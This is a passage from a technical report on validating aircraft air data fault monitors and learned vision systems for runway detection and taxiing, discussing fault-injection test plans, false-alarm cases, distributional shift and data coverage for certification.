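The project plan calls for a database of realistic faults drawn from failure analyses, incidents and airlines' flight data. Airbus also defined the faults for a master's thesis at TU Delft, and they include simultaneous blockages, freezes and biases (Porcescu, 2026, *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures*).

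Injected sensor faults can be more alike than real ones. Airbus' *The Adverse Effects of Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios* objects to a pilot training scenario in which two pitot tubes seal completely at the same moment and stay sealed. In a climb, the two false airspeeds outvote the correct one, and the overspeed protection pulls the nose up, even if the pilot holds the stick fully forward. Airbus writes that this has never occurred in service, because real obstructions differ in timing and character. Most real cases block only the tube's inlet and leave the drain hole open. Airbus decided to remove the scenario from simulators.

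That argument is good for training pilots but weaker for testing a monitor meant to catch what voting misses. The two vanes on Lufthansa 1829 did freeze at nearly the same angle, and covers left on several pitot tubes could give matching errors from the start of the flight. The identical double blockage is worth keeping as a stress test, alongside more realistic cases in which the tubes fail a few seconds apart and to different degrees.

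#### Tests without a fault

NADIR's tests for false alarms are public. *Robustness Cases* (Goupil, 23 June 2026), which Airbus wrote for EASA, uses "robustness" narrowly to mean that a monitor must not report an air data fault when there is none. The last column of the table below gives a likely reason for a false alarm in each case.

| Case | Test | Why healthy sensors might look faulty |
|---|---|---|
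| High angle of attack | Recorded flight tests close to or in a stall | Lift no longer rises with the angle as a simple model expects |
| Sideslip | Recorded cruise with the air arriving from one side | Probes on the two sides meet different airflow |
| Wrong spoiler position | False positions added to recordings for the panels that reduce the wing's lift | A lift model expects a loss of lift that did not happen |
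| Non-standard atmosphere | At least one recorded flight in air far from the standard model | Satellite height and pressure altitude disagree |
| Control inputs | Full back or forward stick for 10 seconds, small double steps, and speed changes of about 1 knot per second | Fast changes expose delays between sensors |
| Windshear and gusts | Simulated winds, including a 30-knot tailwind gust for 5 seconds | Airspeed changes while ground speed hardly does |
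| Real wind | Four wind profiles reconstructed from events in service | Several wind components change irregularly |
| Steady flight | One very long simulated cruise | Small errors can build up in the monitor |

In air 20 °C warmer than standard, an aircraft at a pressure altitude of 10,000 feet is actually at about 10,700 feet. A monitor that compares pressure altitude with satellite height could therefore wrongly report a static port fault.

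A monitor could mistake some of these winds for a pitot failure. One of the windshears builds to 90 knots in 190 seconds, or about half a knot per second. The sealed pitot tube in the earlier example adds 54 knots during a 1,000-foot climb, which is a fairly similar 0.9 knots per second if the climb takes a minute. The 30-knot tailwind gust builds up in two seconds and resembles the sudden drop from a blocked inlet. A monitor could avoid a false alarm by waiting for the gust to pass, but it would then be slower to detect ice.

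Wan and Keviczky (2018), in *Real-Time Fault-Tolerant Moving Horizon Air Data Estimation for the RECONFIGURE Benchmark*, explain how wind can also hide a fault. Their method, tested in an Airbus simulator, uses equations of motion and estimates the wind from the difference between airspeed and ground speed. If an airspeed sensor drifts by 10 metres per second, such an estimator can treat the error as an equal change in the wind and miss the fault. Wan and Keviczky therefore limit the wind estimate. Wind beyond the limit could then look like a fault, so the tests need winds below and above the limit.

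Three of NADIR's four reconstructed profiles come from descents. In one, a strong tailwind and a downdraught raised the angle of attack until the aircraft's protection activated. In another, cabin crew were injured when the aircraft flew through cloud for three or four seconds. The fourth profile reconstructs turbulence at 30,000 feet.

Goupil writes that it is "impossible to be exhaustive", because the conditions combine in so many ways and the project's time is limited. The wind tests have a more specific gap, since the gust cases all take place in cruise and none of the reconstructed events is described as a take-off or final approach. Lopes and colleagues name take-off and landing, along with turbulence and strong gusts, as the times when false alarms are least tolerable. Tests of a monitor for take-off and landing would also need to include low-altitude windshear.

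A monitor that never raised an alarm would pass every one of these cases, so they are useful only alongside tests with faults. Goupil's document describes tests but doesn't give their results. EASA scheduled an invitation-only workshop for 27 May 2026 on the project's final results.

### Model-based monitors at TU Delft

Porcescu's framework is model-based, meaning that it uses equations of motion and is not trained on data. It is built from Kalman filters. Each filter predicts the aircraft's next state from its measured accelerations and rotation, then corrects the prediction with new sensor readings. Each estimator in the framework compares two of these filters. In an earlier version from TU Delft and the German Aerospace Center, one filter assumes that the airspeed sensor is healthy and the other also estimates an unknown fault in it. The estimator then calculates which assumption fits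 the readings better.

Three of these estimators run in parallel, one each for the captain's, first officer's and standby sensors. Each can detect when its own airspeed conflicts with the aircraft's motion and correct it before the system takes the middle of the three results. In Airbus's simulator, the framework recovered the true airspeed and angle of attack even when every physical sensor was faulty in a different way.

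Identical faults should in principle be no harder to handle, because each estimator checks its sensors against the aircraft's motion. But if a shared weakness in their equations causes one estimator to classify a gust as a fault, the other two probably will too, and taking the middle result won't help.

In the earlier version, performance depended strongly on the shape of the fault. Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, simulated ten minutes of flight in a small business jet. Without sensor noise, the system recognised a sudden error of 2 metres per second at once. It needed 30 seconds to recognise a slowly growing error, and a repeatedly freezing signal produced spikes in the corrected airspeed. With noise, the sudden-error test produced many false alarms, and the calculated probability of a fault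 did not change when the fault began. The summary table still rates that case "accurately predicted", perhaps because the corrected airspeed stayed close to the actual value.

The error was still small when the alarm came after 30 seconds. It grew by 0.0065 per second, presumably in metres per second, so it had reached only about 0.2 metres per second. Janakiraman and colleagues used this error to represent a sealed pitot tube, but it grows too slowly to represent one well. In the 1,000-foot-per-minute climb, the error from a sealed tube grows about 70 times as fast. Testers should report how large the error was at detection as well as how long detection took.

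Janakiraman and colleagues also noticed that their filter didn't start up correctly if the fault was already present. They cite an Airbus article in which 44 of 55 cases of unreliable airspeed at take-off came from an obstructed pitot tube. Insects or dirt can block the tube while an aircraft is parked. A test plan should therefore include faults that exist before the system is switched on.

### Learned monitors

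*Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned alternative from Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, trained on about 100 hours of test flights by a single-aisle airliner. For each air data measurement, one model estimates the correct value from other current readings, and a second, a recurrent neural network, uses recent history. A large difference between the reading and the estimate indicates a fault. The demonstration simulated a scaling error, in which ice made an angle-of-attack vane less sensitive.

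Lima Lopes and colleagues limit the task to a fault in one of the sensors. Ice that affects a vane and a pitot tube together would fall outside this limit, although it is exactly the kind of failure that NADIR identifies as a concern. A hundred hours of data also provides very little exposure to rare weather. Even if all of it were test data and produced no false alarms, it would only support a claim that the false alarm rate is below about one per 33 hours.

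Mersha, Dai and Hirota (2026), in *Physics-based fault detection for aircraft angle of attack sensors*, compared physics-based and learned methods on data from a research aircraft. The physics-based methods detected gradually growing faults in about 0.2 seconds, against 0.4 for the learned ones. When the sensors were noisy, the recurrent network did better and raised fewer false alarms. They favour combining the two approaches, which seems sensible, since choosing by detection delay alone would have meant picking the method that copes worse with noise.

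A learned monitor can also begin to follow a faulty sensor's signal. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023), a neural network estimated a simulated system's state from several sensors. When one sensor failed smoothly, the network detected a fault but could not identify the sensor responsible, because its estimate began to follow the faulty signal and the difference between the two shrank. It did identify the sensor when the failure was abrupt, so tests that used only sudden faults would have missed the problem.

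### Is a virtual sensor independent?

A virtual sensor can replace a failed sensor only if its own inputs are still usable after the failure. *Safety Analysis of a Certifiable Air Data System Based on Synthetic Sensors* (Lerro and Battipede, 2021) describes a system for small aircraft that uses neural networks instead of vanes. It estimates the angle of attack by subtracting the flight-path angle from the aircraft's pitch, and a network then corrects the result. The system uses attitude, satellite data and control-surface positions, but also measurements from the pitot tube.

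This arrangement has no vane that could jam, but a blocked pitot tube can still affect it. Suppose the system calculates the flight path angle from vertical speed and airspeed. An aircraft climbing at 15 metres per second with an airspeed of 77 metres per second has a flight path angle of about 11.2°. If the blocked tube gives an airspeed of 105, the calculated angle is 8.2°, and the first estimate of the angle of attack is 3° too high. The airspeed and the angle of attack are then both wrong, even though the angle of attack is one of the few backups when the airspeed is in doubt.

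Even an occasional shared cause of failure can produce errors as often as a safety target allows. Suppose a vane fails once in 100,000 hours, and one failure in ten comes from ice that also ruins the virtual sensor. Both would then be wrong together about once in a million hours, which alone equals the limit for erroneous air data in Lerro and Battipede's system. Their safety analysis covers normal operation and loss of function, but not degraded performance.

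Choosing inputs by how well they predict the target can make the problem worse. *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System* (2026) describes a recurrent network whose developers checked several flight variables for correlation with the airflow angles. Correlation measured on healthy flights doesn't show which sensors could fail together. For example, a second vane would correlate almost perfectly with the first, but it might freeze in the same ice.

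Wan and Keviczky kept measured airspeed out of their motion equations because it might be faulty, and used ground speed and estimated wind instead. Developers of a learned sensor can make the same choice, but they still need to test it. For each cause of failure, such as ice, a lost power supply or a maintenance mistake, they should list every input it affects and inject faults into all of those inputs together. They should include indirect effects, such as an altitude that the air data computer has corrected with the wrong Mach number.

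### Finding the point where degradation becomes unacceptable

A sensor can get gradually worse, so someone has to decide when it is no longer good enough. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu propose a method that expresses situational awareness as a distance. Situational awareness is an accurate picture of what is happening around the aircraft, which a pilot normally judges.

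They simulated a surveillance drone that tracks an approaching military aircraft with an infrared sensor and a radar. It must withdraw when the other aircraft is 20 nautical miles away and flee at 10. Each sensor has random errors in horizontal angle, vertical angle and range. Costello and Xu set the typical size of each error to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees or nautical miles) and ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. They measured the distance between the true position of the approaching aircraft and the position the drone calculated from both sensors, then fitted an equation. At 20 miles, the predicted error in metres is

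−528 + 57.4A₁ + 54.1E₁ + 4.7R₁ + 54.6A₂ + 61.4E₂ − 10.2R₂

Here A, E and R are the typical errors in horizontal angle, vertical angle and range, with 1 for the infrared sensor and 2 for the radar. Costello and Xu set the largest acceptable error at 800 metres at a range of 20 miles and 400 metres at a range of 10 miles, based partly on the opinion of four senior naval officers. The approaching aircraft covers 800 metres in about five seconds. To allow for error in the equations, Costello and Xu lowered the limits for the predicted values to 727 and 363 metres.

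If all six typical errors are 5, the equations predict about 582 metres at 20 miles and 443 metres at 10 miles. The same degraded sensors are therefore good enough for deciding to withdraw but not for deciding to flee.

In 25 further runs, the predictions were wrong by an average of 6% at 20 miles and 9% at 10 miles, but by up to 30% in a single run. The 10% margin is therefore too small to cover every error. The decisions were still safe, because the rule accepted none of the runs in which the actual error exceeded the limit. However, at 10 miles it rejected 7 of the 15 acceptable runs.

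In the equation, a larger range error in the radar lowers the predicted position error, which makes no physical sense as a general rule. This is probably because every run used the same sequence of random draws, in which the errors may have happened to cancel. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the runs with different random draws, and the equation should not serve as a limit until someone has done that.

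The basic approach transfers well to the airspeed network. Developers first set the largest acceptable output error, then make the sensors worse in many combinations until the network's error exceeds that limit. A neural network's output can change abruptly, so a straight-line equation may fit it badly, and developers should run extra tests close to the apparent limit. They also need to vary bias, drift and delay, because Costello and Xu varied only random error.

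### What validation should cover

A test plan has to specify the type of fault, its size, how it starts, how long it lasts, the phase of flight and which sensors it affects together. For each test, it should record the output error, the detection delay, the sensor excluded and what happens after the fault clears. The matrix below applies this to an invented aircraft with three pitot tubes. The aircraft's safety assessment allows the airspeed output to be wrong by more than 5 metres per second for at most 2 seconds.

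| Condition | Onset and duration | Flight phase | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tubes sealed, inlet and drain | Within 3 seconds of each other; until landing | Level at 5,000 feet and 150 knots, then a climb at 1,000 feet per minute | Exclude both within 11 seconds of starting the climb; keep the healthy tube |
| All three inlets blocked | A few seconds apart; clear after 40 seconds | Cruise | Switch to an estimate within 2 seconds; use the tubes again only after 10 seconds of agreement |
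| Two sensors 300 pascals too high | Present at power-up; permanent | Approach, slowing from 70 to 40 metres per second | Exclude both before the speed falls to 46 metres per second |
| All three sensors drifting by 1 pascal a minute | Gradual; five hours | Cruise, then approach | Warn before the approach begins |
| Two sensors frozen | Sudden; until landing | Steady cruise, then descent | Exclude both within 2 seconds of the error passing 5 metres per second |
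| Ice on the wings, all three tubes and the vane | Over one minute; ten minutes | Climb | Disengage, warn the crew and mark the output invalid |
| No fault, 30-knot tailwind gust | Builds in 2 seconds; lasts 5 | Approach | Follow the real change in airspeed; exclude nothing |
| The same gust, with one inlet blocked | Blockage begins during the gust; until landing | Approach | Exclude only the blocked tube |
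| No fault | Ten hours | Steady cruise | No alarm and no growing error |

Some of these limits come from simple calculations. In the first row, the error reaches 5 metres per second about 9 seconds into the climb, which leaves 2 more seconds. In the third row, the error from the 300-pascal offset exceeds 5 metres per second once the speed falls below about 46 metres per second.

The matrix already gives 7,560 combinations before weather is included: six types of fault, three sizes, three kinds of onset, four durations, five flight phases and seven ways to choose one or more of three tubes. Testers can run the cases rated most dangerous in the safety assessment and sample the rest at random. Janakiraman and colleagues recount that Boeing did something similar for the 777, replaying recorded sensor data through production units and inserting faults at random.

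Replayed data can't show how the aircraft would respond to the system's output. If a false airspeed makes the autopilot raise the nose, the aircraft in the recording still flies level. Testing any fault that can affect the controls therefore also requires a simulator in which the system's output steers the aircraft. Chernetsov and Laabs (2023), in work for another EASA project, classify failures by the pattern they produce at the output of the flight control laws. This helps in choosing test cases, because two different sensor faults may call for the same test if they move the controls in the same way.

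The test results then have to go back into the safety assessment. Lerro and Battipede's system is allowed to lose an air data function at most once in 100,000 flight hours and to give erroneous data at most once in a million hours. If dangerous sensor faults occur once in 100,000 hours and a monitor misses one in 20, counting late detections as misses, erroneous data occurs once in two million hours, which meets the limit. If the system disengages after each detected fault, these disengagements use up 95% of the allowance for lost functions. One false alarm every 20,000 hours would raise total losses to about six times the limit, so the monitor would fail because of false alarms even though it catches enough faults.

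## What happens in conditions the data never included?

A network can give a wrong answer even when every sensor works, because its training examples may not determine the right one. Suppose developers train the airspeed network only at speeds from 60 to 80 metres per second. Many curves fit those examples, and they can differ widely at 120. A common type of network, built from straight-line pieces, continues in a straight line far enough outside its training data. If that line has the correct slope at 80 metres per second, the network outputs 130 when the aircraft is flying at 120. AVSI lists this failure as "distributional shift", in which a system doesn't detect that its surroundings differ from those in its training data.

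### Four kinds of new condition

A parameter that the developers know about can take a value that the data doesn't include. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of runway pictures in which the aircraft descends at an angle between 1.8° and 5.2°. The standard approach to London City Airport is 5.5°, so the runway would look taller in the picture than in any example from that set at the same distance.

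Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. A data set might contain snowy runways by day and bare runways at night, but no snowy runways at night. Checking that each value is within its permitted range would not flag a snowy runway at night, although light reflected from the snow could make the image unlike either group of examples.

Sometimes the condition depends on a parameter that nobody listed. Kaakai and colleagues call this "novelty". The developers of a taxiing system might list time of day and cloud cover but forget the aircraft's own shadow, which can fall across the centreline.

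In other cases, the relation between the input and the correct output changes. For example, a network might learn to estimate distance directly from the runway's apparent width, using only examples of runways 45 metres wide. With the camera from the earlier examples, such a runway appears 30 pixels wide at 3 kilometres. A runway 30 metres wide also appears 30 pixels wide at 2 kilometres, so the network would place the aircraft a kilometre too far away.

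The probability of an input x together with its correct output y has two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes which outputs are correct for a given input. New values and new combinations change p(x), while the narrower runway changes p(y | x). An unlisted parameter can change either one. For example, a shadow changes p(x) by altering the picture, and hot air changes p(y | x) by altering the correct airspeed for the same two pressures.

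More examples can help with a change in p(x), but they can't make a network give two different answers for the same input. If half the training runways were 45 metres wide and half were 30, a network trained on squared error would learn to output 2.5 kilometres for any runway that appears 30 pixels wide, which is wrong by 500 metres in both cases. The network needs another input that distinguishes the runways, such as the width from an airport database.

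### What a held-out score measures

The average error on any set of data is

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

where e is the error rate in one condition and p is that condition's share of the data. Suppose a runway detector misses 1% of runways by day and 60% at night. If 2% of the test pictures are from night flights, the overall miss rate is about 2.2%. An airline that makes 30% of its landings at night would get 18.7%. If the test had no night pictures at all, the result would be 1% and would give no hint of a problem.

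Held-out data usually share the gaps in the training data, as the validation set of summer pictures did in the earlier example. They can also nearly duplicate the training data, because a random split puts successive, almost identical camera frames in both sets. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes this redundancy in real photographs from Airbus, where pictures of the same airport tend to look alike.

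In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, say that certification data should at minimum come from separate flights and preferably be collected by an independent party. Using separate flights removes the near-copies, but the flights may still share an airport, a season, a camera and an aircraft. A test at new airports supports a claim about performance at new airports, but not in new seasons.

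The number of withheld airports also matters more than the number of pictures. If one airport in 20 has some feature that makes the network fail, a test set from eight randomly chosen airports has about a two-in-three chance of including no such airport, however many pictures it contains.

Gariel and colleagues add that no single statistic is enough. Their network for detecting other aircraft had an average precision of 79%, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. When they divided the results into four bands by distance, the score was lower for more distant aircraft. Breaking down a score this way is worth doing, but it can only expose weaknesses in conditions that the test data contain.

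### Experiments in simulators

#### Shadows on the runway

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses a camera on the right wing to estimate an aircraft's heading and its offset from the runway centreline, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The Berkeley team members did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps in the training data.

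The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second run. It managed this in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and left the runway in 9.1%. When researchers repeated failed cases using the true position instead of the network's estimate, the controller succeeded every time, so the fault lay with the network.

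The network performed poorly in the dim light of early morning and very poorly about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses the first and hides its markings. At 8 a.m. it did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture on sunny afternoons. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared, which is unusually direct evidence that the shadow caused them. They had also tried adding tyre marks to the runway, which made almost no difference.

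A 2021 failure analysis by He, Yu and colleagues at NASA and Boeing, *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, found a similar weakness in a taxiing network trained on pictures from 9 a.m. In X-Plane simulations, the network's success rate stayed fairly high until about 1 p.m., then dropped sharply as the wing's shadow entered the picture. The failures were large, since a run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline.

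He and colleagues also varied the camera's brightness and contrast, with 1,500 pictures in each run. In most failed runs the aircraft veered left and ended up on the grass, though in one it ran out of fuel. The boundary between good and bad settings was not a straight line, so testing brightness and contrast separately would not have found it. They treated these settings as camera faults, although fog also lowers contrast.

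#### Day and night on one runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report by General Electric companies for the FAA, compares five small networks that estimate an aircraft's offset and heading from pictures of one runway in the X-Plane simulator. Four networks each learned from about 45,000 pictures in a single condition, and the fifth learned from all of those pictures. The numbers below are squared errors, so lower is better.

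| Training pictures | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's typical error was nearly seven times as large at night as in the morning. The preprocessing shifts every picture to the same average brightness, so darkness alone doesn't explain the larger error. The pattern of light and dark must also have changed, probably because lights mark out a runway at night.

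The combined network did better at night than the network trained only on night pictures, although it also had four times as many examples. In each daytime condition, it did somewhat worse than the network trained only on that condition, and under overcast skies its squared error was more than double that of the overcast-only network. Paul and colleagues call its daytime performance comparable, which overstates how well it did under overcast skies.

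The network trained on morning pictures did much better on afternoon pictures than the one studied by He and colleagues. The preprocessing may be the reason, since it crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the picture to 8 by 16 pixels. Separate pictures are also an easier test than a run in which each steering error affects the next picture.

#### Five sources of runway pictures

Bougacha and colleagues, from French research institutes and companies including Airbus and Thales, generated about 110,000 pictures of runways at 260 airports. They used two flight simulators and three virtual globes, which drape satellite photographs over a model of the Earth. About half of the airports were used for training and the other half for testing. All the pictures show good weather, so the experiment tests new airports and new ways of drawing them.

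They trained 11 detectors: five on one source each, five on all but one source, and one on all five sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of airports that weren't in its training data but poorly on every other source, so new airports were not its main difficulty. A team with only X-Plane images could have followed good practice by withholding half the airports for testing and still got a misleadingly good score.

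The detector trained on all five sources did best on average, though leaving out one source usually reduced performance only slightly. Detectors trained on images from either ArcGIS or Bing Maps, two similar virtual globes, also worked fairly well on images from the other. Variety in the training data clearly helped, but the detectors were trained and tested on artificial images, so these results don't measure performance in flight.

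A second experiment tested images containing runways just outside the ODD. The aircraft was not quite lined up with these runways, and at least one parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. A detector trained to report only runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways, or 57%. Training on both groups raised this to 95%, but average precision on runways inside the ODD fell from 0.70 to 0.63 because the score counted the extra detections as false. Detecting runways outside the ODD is useful only if the system is supposed to use them, and a 57% detection rate would be a serious problem for a system that must ignore a neighbouring runway.

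#### A drone landing in fog and dust

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments*, simulated 966 searches for a landing marker in three cities, under different light and in sunny, foggy or dusty weather. They compared fixed search patterns with a learned search policy. A learned detector recognised the marker in every case.

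Weather made little difference. Among spiral searches that could climb over obstacles, 33% of both the successes and the failures took place in sunshine, and fog and dust were about equally thick in both groups. The failed searches started higher, at an average of 22.8 metres compared with 19.0 for the successful ones. The city's layout also mattered. Searches that spiralled at a fixed height had no collisions among low buildings but collided 47.5% of the time among tall ones.

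The fog and dust were moderate, and the weather was probably not new to the detector, because Yao and colleagues had adapted it with aerial pictures from varied conditions. The results therefore don't show that learned vision can handle unfamiliar weather. The learned policy never collided, but it found the marker in only 24% of searches, against 61% for the better spiral. It had trained in a simplified environment, but it was also designed to search less thoroughly, so the gap can't be attributed to novelty alone.

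### Experiments with real data

#### Night photographs

Chigot and colleagues provide the best evidence on simulated pictures because they tested on real photographs. Their test set had 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight airports that appeared in no training set. No detector was trained on real night photographs. The simulated pictures came from X-Plane and covered 199 airports.

| Training pictures | Average precision by day | Average precision at night |
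|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both sets, with extra training to represent real and simulated runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Simulated pictures nearly tripled the night score, a gain too large to dismiss, but the best night score was still well below the day score. The differences among the three night scores above 43 are too small to mean much because the photographs came from just eight airports.

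The experiment does not isolate the benefit of night pictures, because the simulated set also had ten times as many pictures and airports as the real set. Chigot and colleagues trained a detector on simulated daytime pictures alone, but they report only its daytime score, so the results don't show how much of the improvement it would have achieved at night.

This success with X-Plane seems to conflict with *LARD 2.0*. One likely reason is that Chigot and colleagues' detector had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which they suggest gave it features useful for real images. The real-photograph detector was also easy to match because it was trained on only 1,000 rather repetitive examples.

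#### Flights over new scenes

Daedalean and the FAA tested a runway landing system in real flights, and AVweb (2022) reports that it identified runways both inside and outside its training data. Their safety assessment assumes daylight and good visibility, so the system's success on new runways is not evidence of how it would perform at night or in fog.

In *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a small drone trained in simulation on regularly shaped gaps flew through real openings with very different shapes. *Ask to Land* (2026) describes real drone landings on familiar and unfamiliar platforms, with ten trials for each type. Failures often involved small platforms, such as a black stool. These flights show that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real drone, but they are far too few to support a safety claim.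 Even ten successes in ten trials would only support a failure rate below about 26%.

#### A falling angle in a wind tunnel

*Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* (Smith, Swift and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that did well on a manoeuvre missing from its training data. The team put a hollow steel cone in a hypersonic wind tunnel at Sandia National Laboratories and measured its vibration with 48 sensors on the inside. The network estimated the air speed and angle of attack from 16 milliseconds of vibration at a time.

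The team withheld the middle tenth of each 16-second run for testing, so the network never trained on an angle falling from 6° to 3°. Its estimates still followed the angle well at Mach 8, and Smith and colleagues call the agreement at Mach 5 "decent". Across the nine runs with non-zero angles, the average error was 0.44° after smoothing, and 90% of errors were below 1.04°.

The manoeuvre was less new to the network than it sounds. If the whole 3° fall took place within the withheld 1.6 seconds, the angle changed by only 0.03° during each 16-millisecond input, so each input would have been almost the same as one recorded at a steady angle. The training data also came from the same run, immediately before and after the withheld period.

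Smith and colleagues withheld increasing amounts of each run from training, up to half. When the tunnel conditions were constant, the error did not rise systematically. When the angle varied, the error grew as more intermediate angles were left out of training. They did not withhold complete runs, so the results don't show whether the network would work in new tunnel conditions or had partly learned features peculiar to each run.

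### When is success likely?

The wind-tunnel network mostly had to interpolate, or fill gaps between examples. Interpolation works well when the correct output changes smoothly across the gap. Suppose the airspeed network has examples at 60 and 80 metres per second and joins them with a straight line in pressure. Its largest error between them is 0.7 metres per second. If it continues beyond the data from 80 to 100, in a straight line with the curve's slope at 80, the error reaches 2.5 metres per second.

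The assumption that behavior changes smoothly can also fail within the range the training data covers. Lift rises steadily with the angle of attack until the wing stalls, and then it can drop. A network trained on examples from both sides of the stall but none near it may get the transition badly wrong.

"Between" is also harder to define when there are many inputs. If each of 100 independent inputs stays within its training range 99% of the time, all 100 are within range at once only 37% of the time. The idea applies even less well to pictures. A runway outlined by lights does not lie between pictures taken at noon and at four in the afternoon, and the networks of Paul and colleagues failed in that case.

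Building known physics into a network can reduce how much it has to learn from data. If developers use the pressure formula and let the network learn only a small correction, the output at 120 metres per second should stay close to the truth even without training examples at that speed. But a formula that assumes a fixed air density would still be wrong on a hot day.

### What can more data fix?

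#### Augmentation

Data augmentation means creating altered copies of existing examples or varying their parameters at random, and it is best guided by measurements. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone policy whose developers varied mass and moments of inertia by 10% either way in simulation. They also blurred the depth images, because blur best matched the errors they had found in outdoor tests.

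Paul and colleagues propose requiring augmentation to cover all known input variations that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions, apart from deliberate attacks. This requirement leaves out variations that nobody has identified. For example, someone had to suspect that shadows mattered before drawing them on TaxiNet's pictures. Paul and colleagues expect foreseeable conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes, so some legitimate inputs will always be new.

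#### Simulation

A simulator can combine conditions that are rare or dangerous to collect data in, and it labels every picture exactly. Fremont and colleagues used X-Plane to generate a more varied training set for TaxiNet, the same size as the old one. Training on it raised the success rate from 55% to 82% and eliminated the problems with clouds and time of day. The runway crossing still caused failures, so they trained another version with more pictures from that area. This raised the overall rate to 86%, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres at the crossing and did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

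Adding pictures of a situation the model is known to handle poorly can lower its success rate. When the team continued training the 82% version with 20% more general pictures, its success rate rose to 85%, but when all the additional pictures showed the crossing, the rate fell from 82% to 73%. Developers therefore need to repeat the whole test after each addition.

These improvements were also measured inside X-Plane, which drew both the training and test pictures. A simulator contains only what its makers put in, and its settings can be misleading. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a "light rain" test at 10% would have shown dry weather. AVSI asks developers to qualify a simulator across all foreseeable conditions. For a neural network that uses camera images, that should include comparing its errors on matched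 real and simulated scenes, because simulated pictures that look realistic to people can still differ from real ones in ways that affect the network.

#### Wider collection

Real flights in more places and seasons have a major advantage over the other two methods, because they can reveal a parameter that nobody thought to list. But rare conditions can take many flights to appear. A condition that occurs on one flight in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent flights. Developers also have to notice the condition when it occurs, and a network's errors on new flights are probably the best place to look.

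| New condition | Augmentation | Simulation | Wider collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value of a known parameter | Good for small, well-understood changes | Good if the simulator is accurate there | Good, but extremes may be rare or dangerous |
| New combination of familiar values | Good only if the effects combine simply | Usually the best source | Slow, because there are so many combinations |
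| Unlisted parameter | Helps only by luck | Helps if the simulator happens to include it | The best chance of discovering it |
| Changed relation between input and output | Little use, and harmful if it keeps the old label | Useful if the physics is right and the inputs reveal the change | Can expose the change, but may also require a new input |

The last row describes the case where collecting more data most often helps less than developers expect. If a network misjudges narrow runways, for example, the remedy is to give it the runway's width as an input rather than to photograph hundreds of narrow runways.

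If none of these methods is feasible, AVSI suggests limiting operation to what training and verification covered. Daedalean and the FAA do this by assuming that the flight manual restricts their system to daylight and good visibility. A pilot can obey such a limit because it is easy to tell day from night. No manual can prohibit flight in a condition that nobody has identified, so the aircraft may also need a way to reject unfamiliar inputs in flight.

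## How can a developer show that the data cover the operation?

AVSI included in its project the question of how to determine that a training data set is complete. Data can only be complete relative to a list of conditions, so developers have to write that list before they measure coverage. They start from what the aircraft will do in service and finish with a measure that a reviewer can check.

### From the operation to a coverage measure

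The table follows one condition, snow on the runway, through the steps for the runway camera. The figures are invented.

| Step | Result for snow |
|---|---|
| Operational domain | The aircraft lands on paved runways all year, including after snowfall |
| ODD parameter | Share of the runway surface under snow |
| Range | 0 to 50%; above that, the pilot lands without the function |
| Expected frequency | Some snow on 3% of landings, from airport weather records |
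| Data requirement | 600 approaches with snow, at 20 or more airports over two winters, with the production camera; a third of the airports kept for testing |
| Coverage measure | Every snow bin occurs with every bin of every other parameter in at least five approaches |

"Winter" would be easier to record than snow cover, but a set of winter pictures may contain no snow. If the network later fails on patchy snow, the links between the steps help the developer find out whether the problem was the choice of parameter, its range or the data collection.

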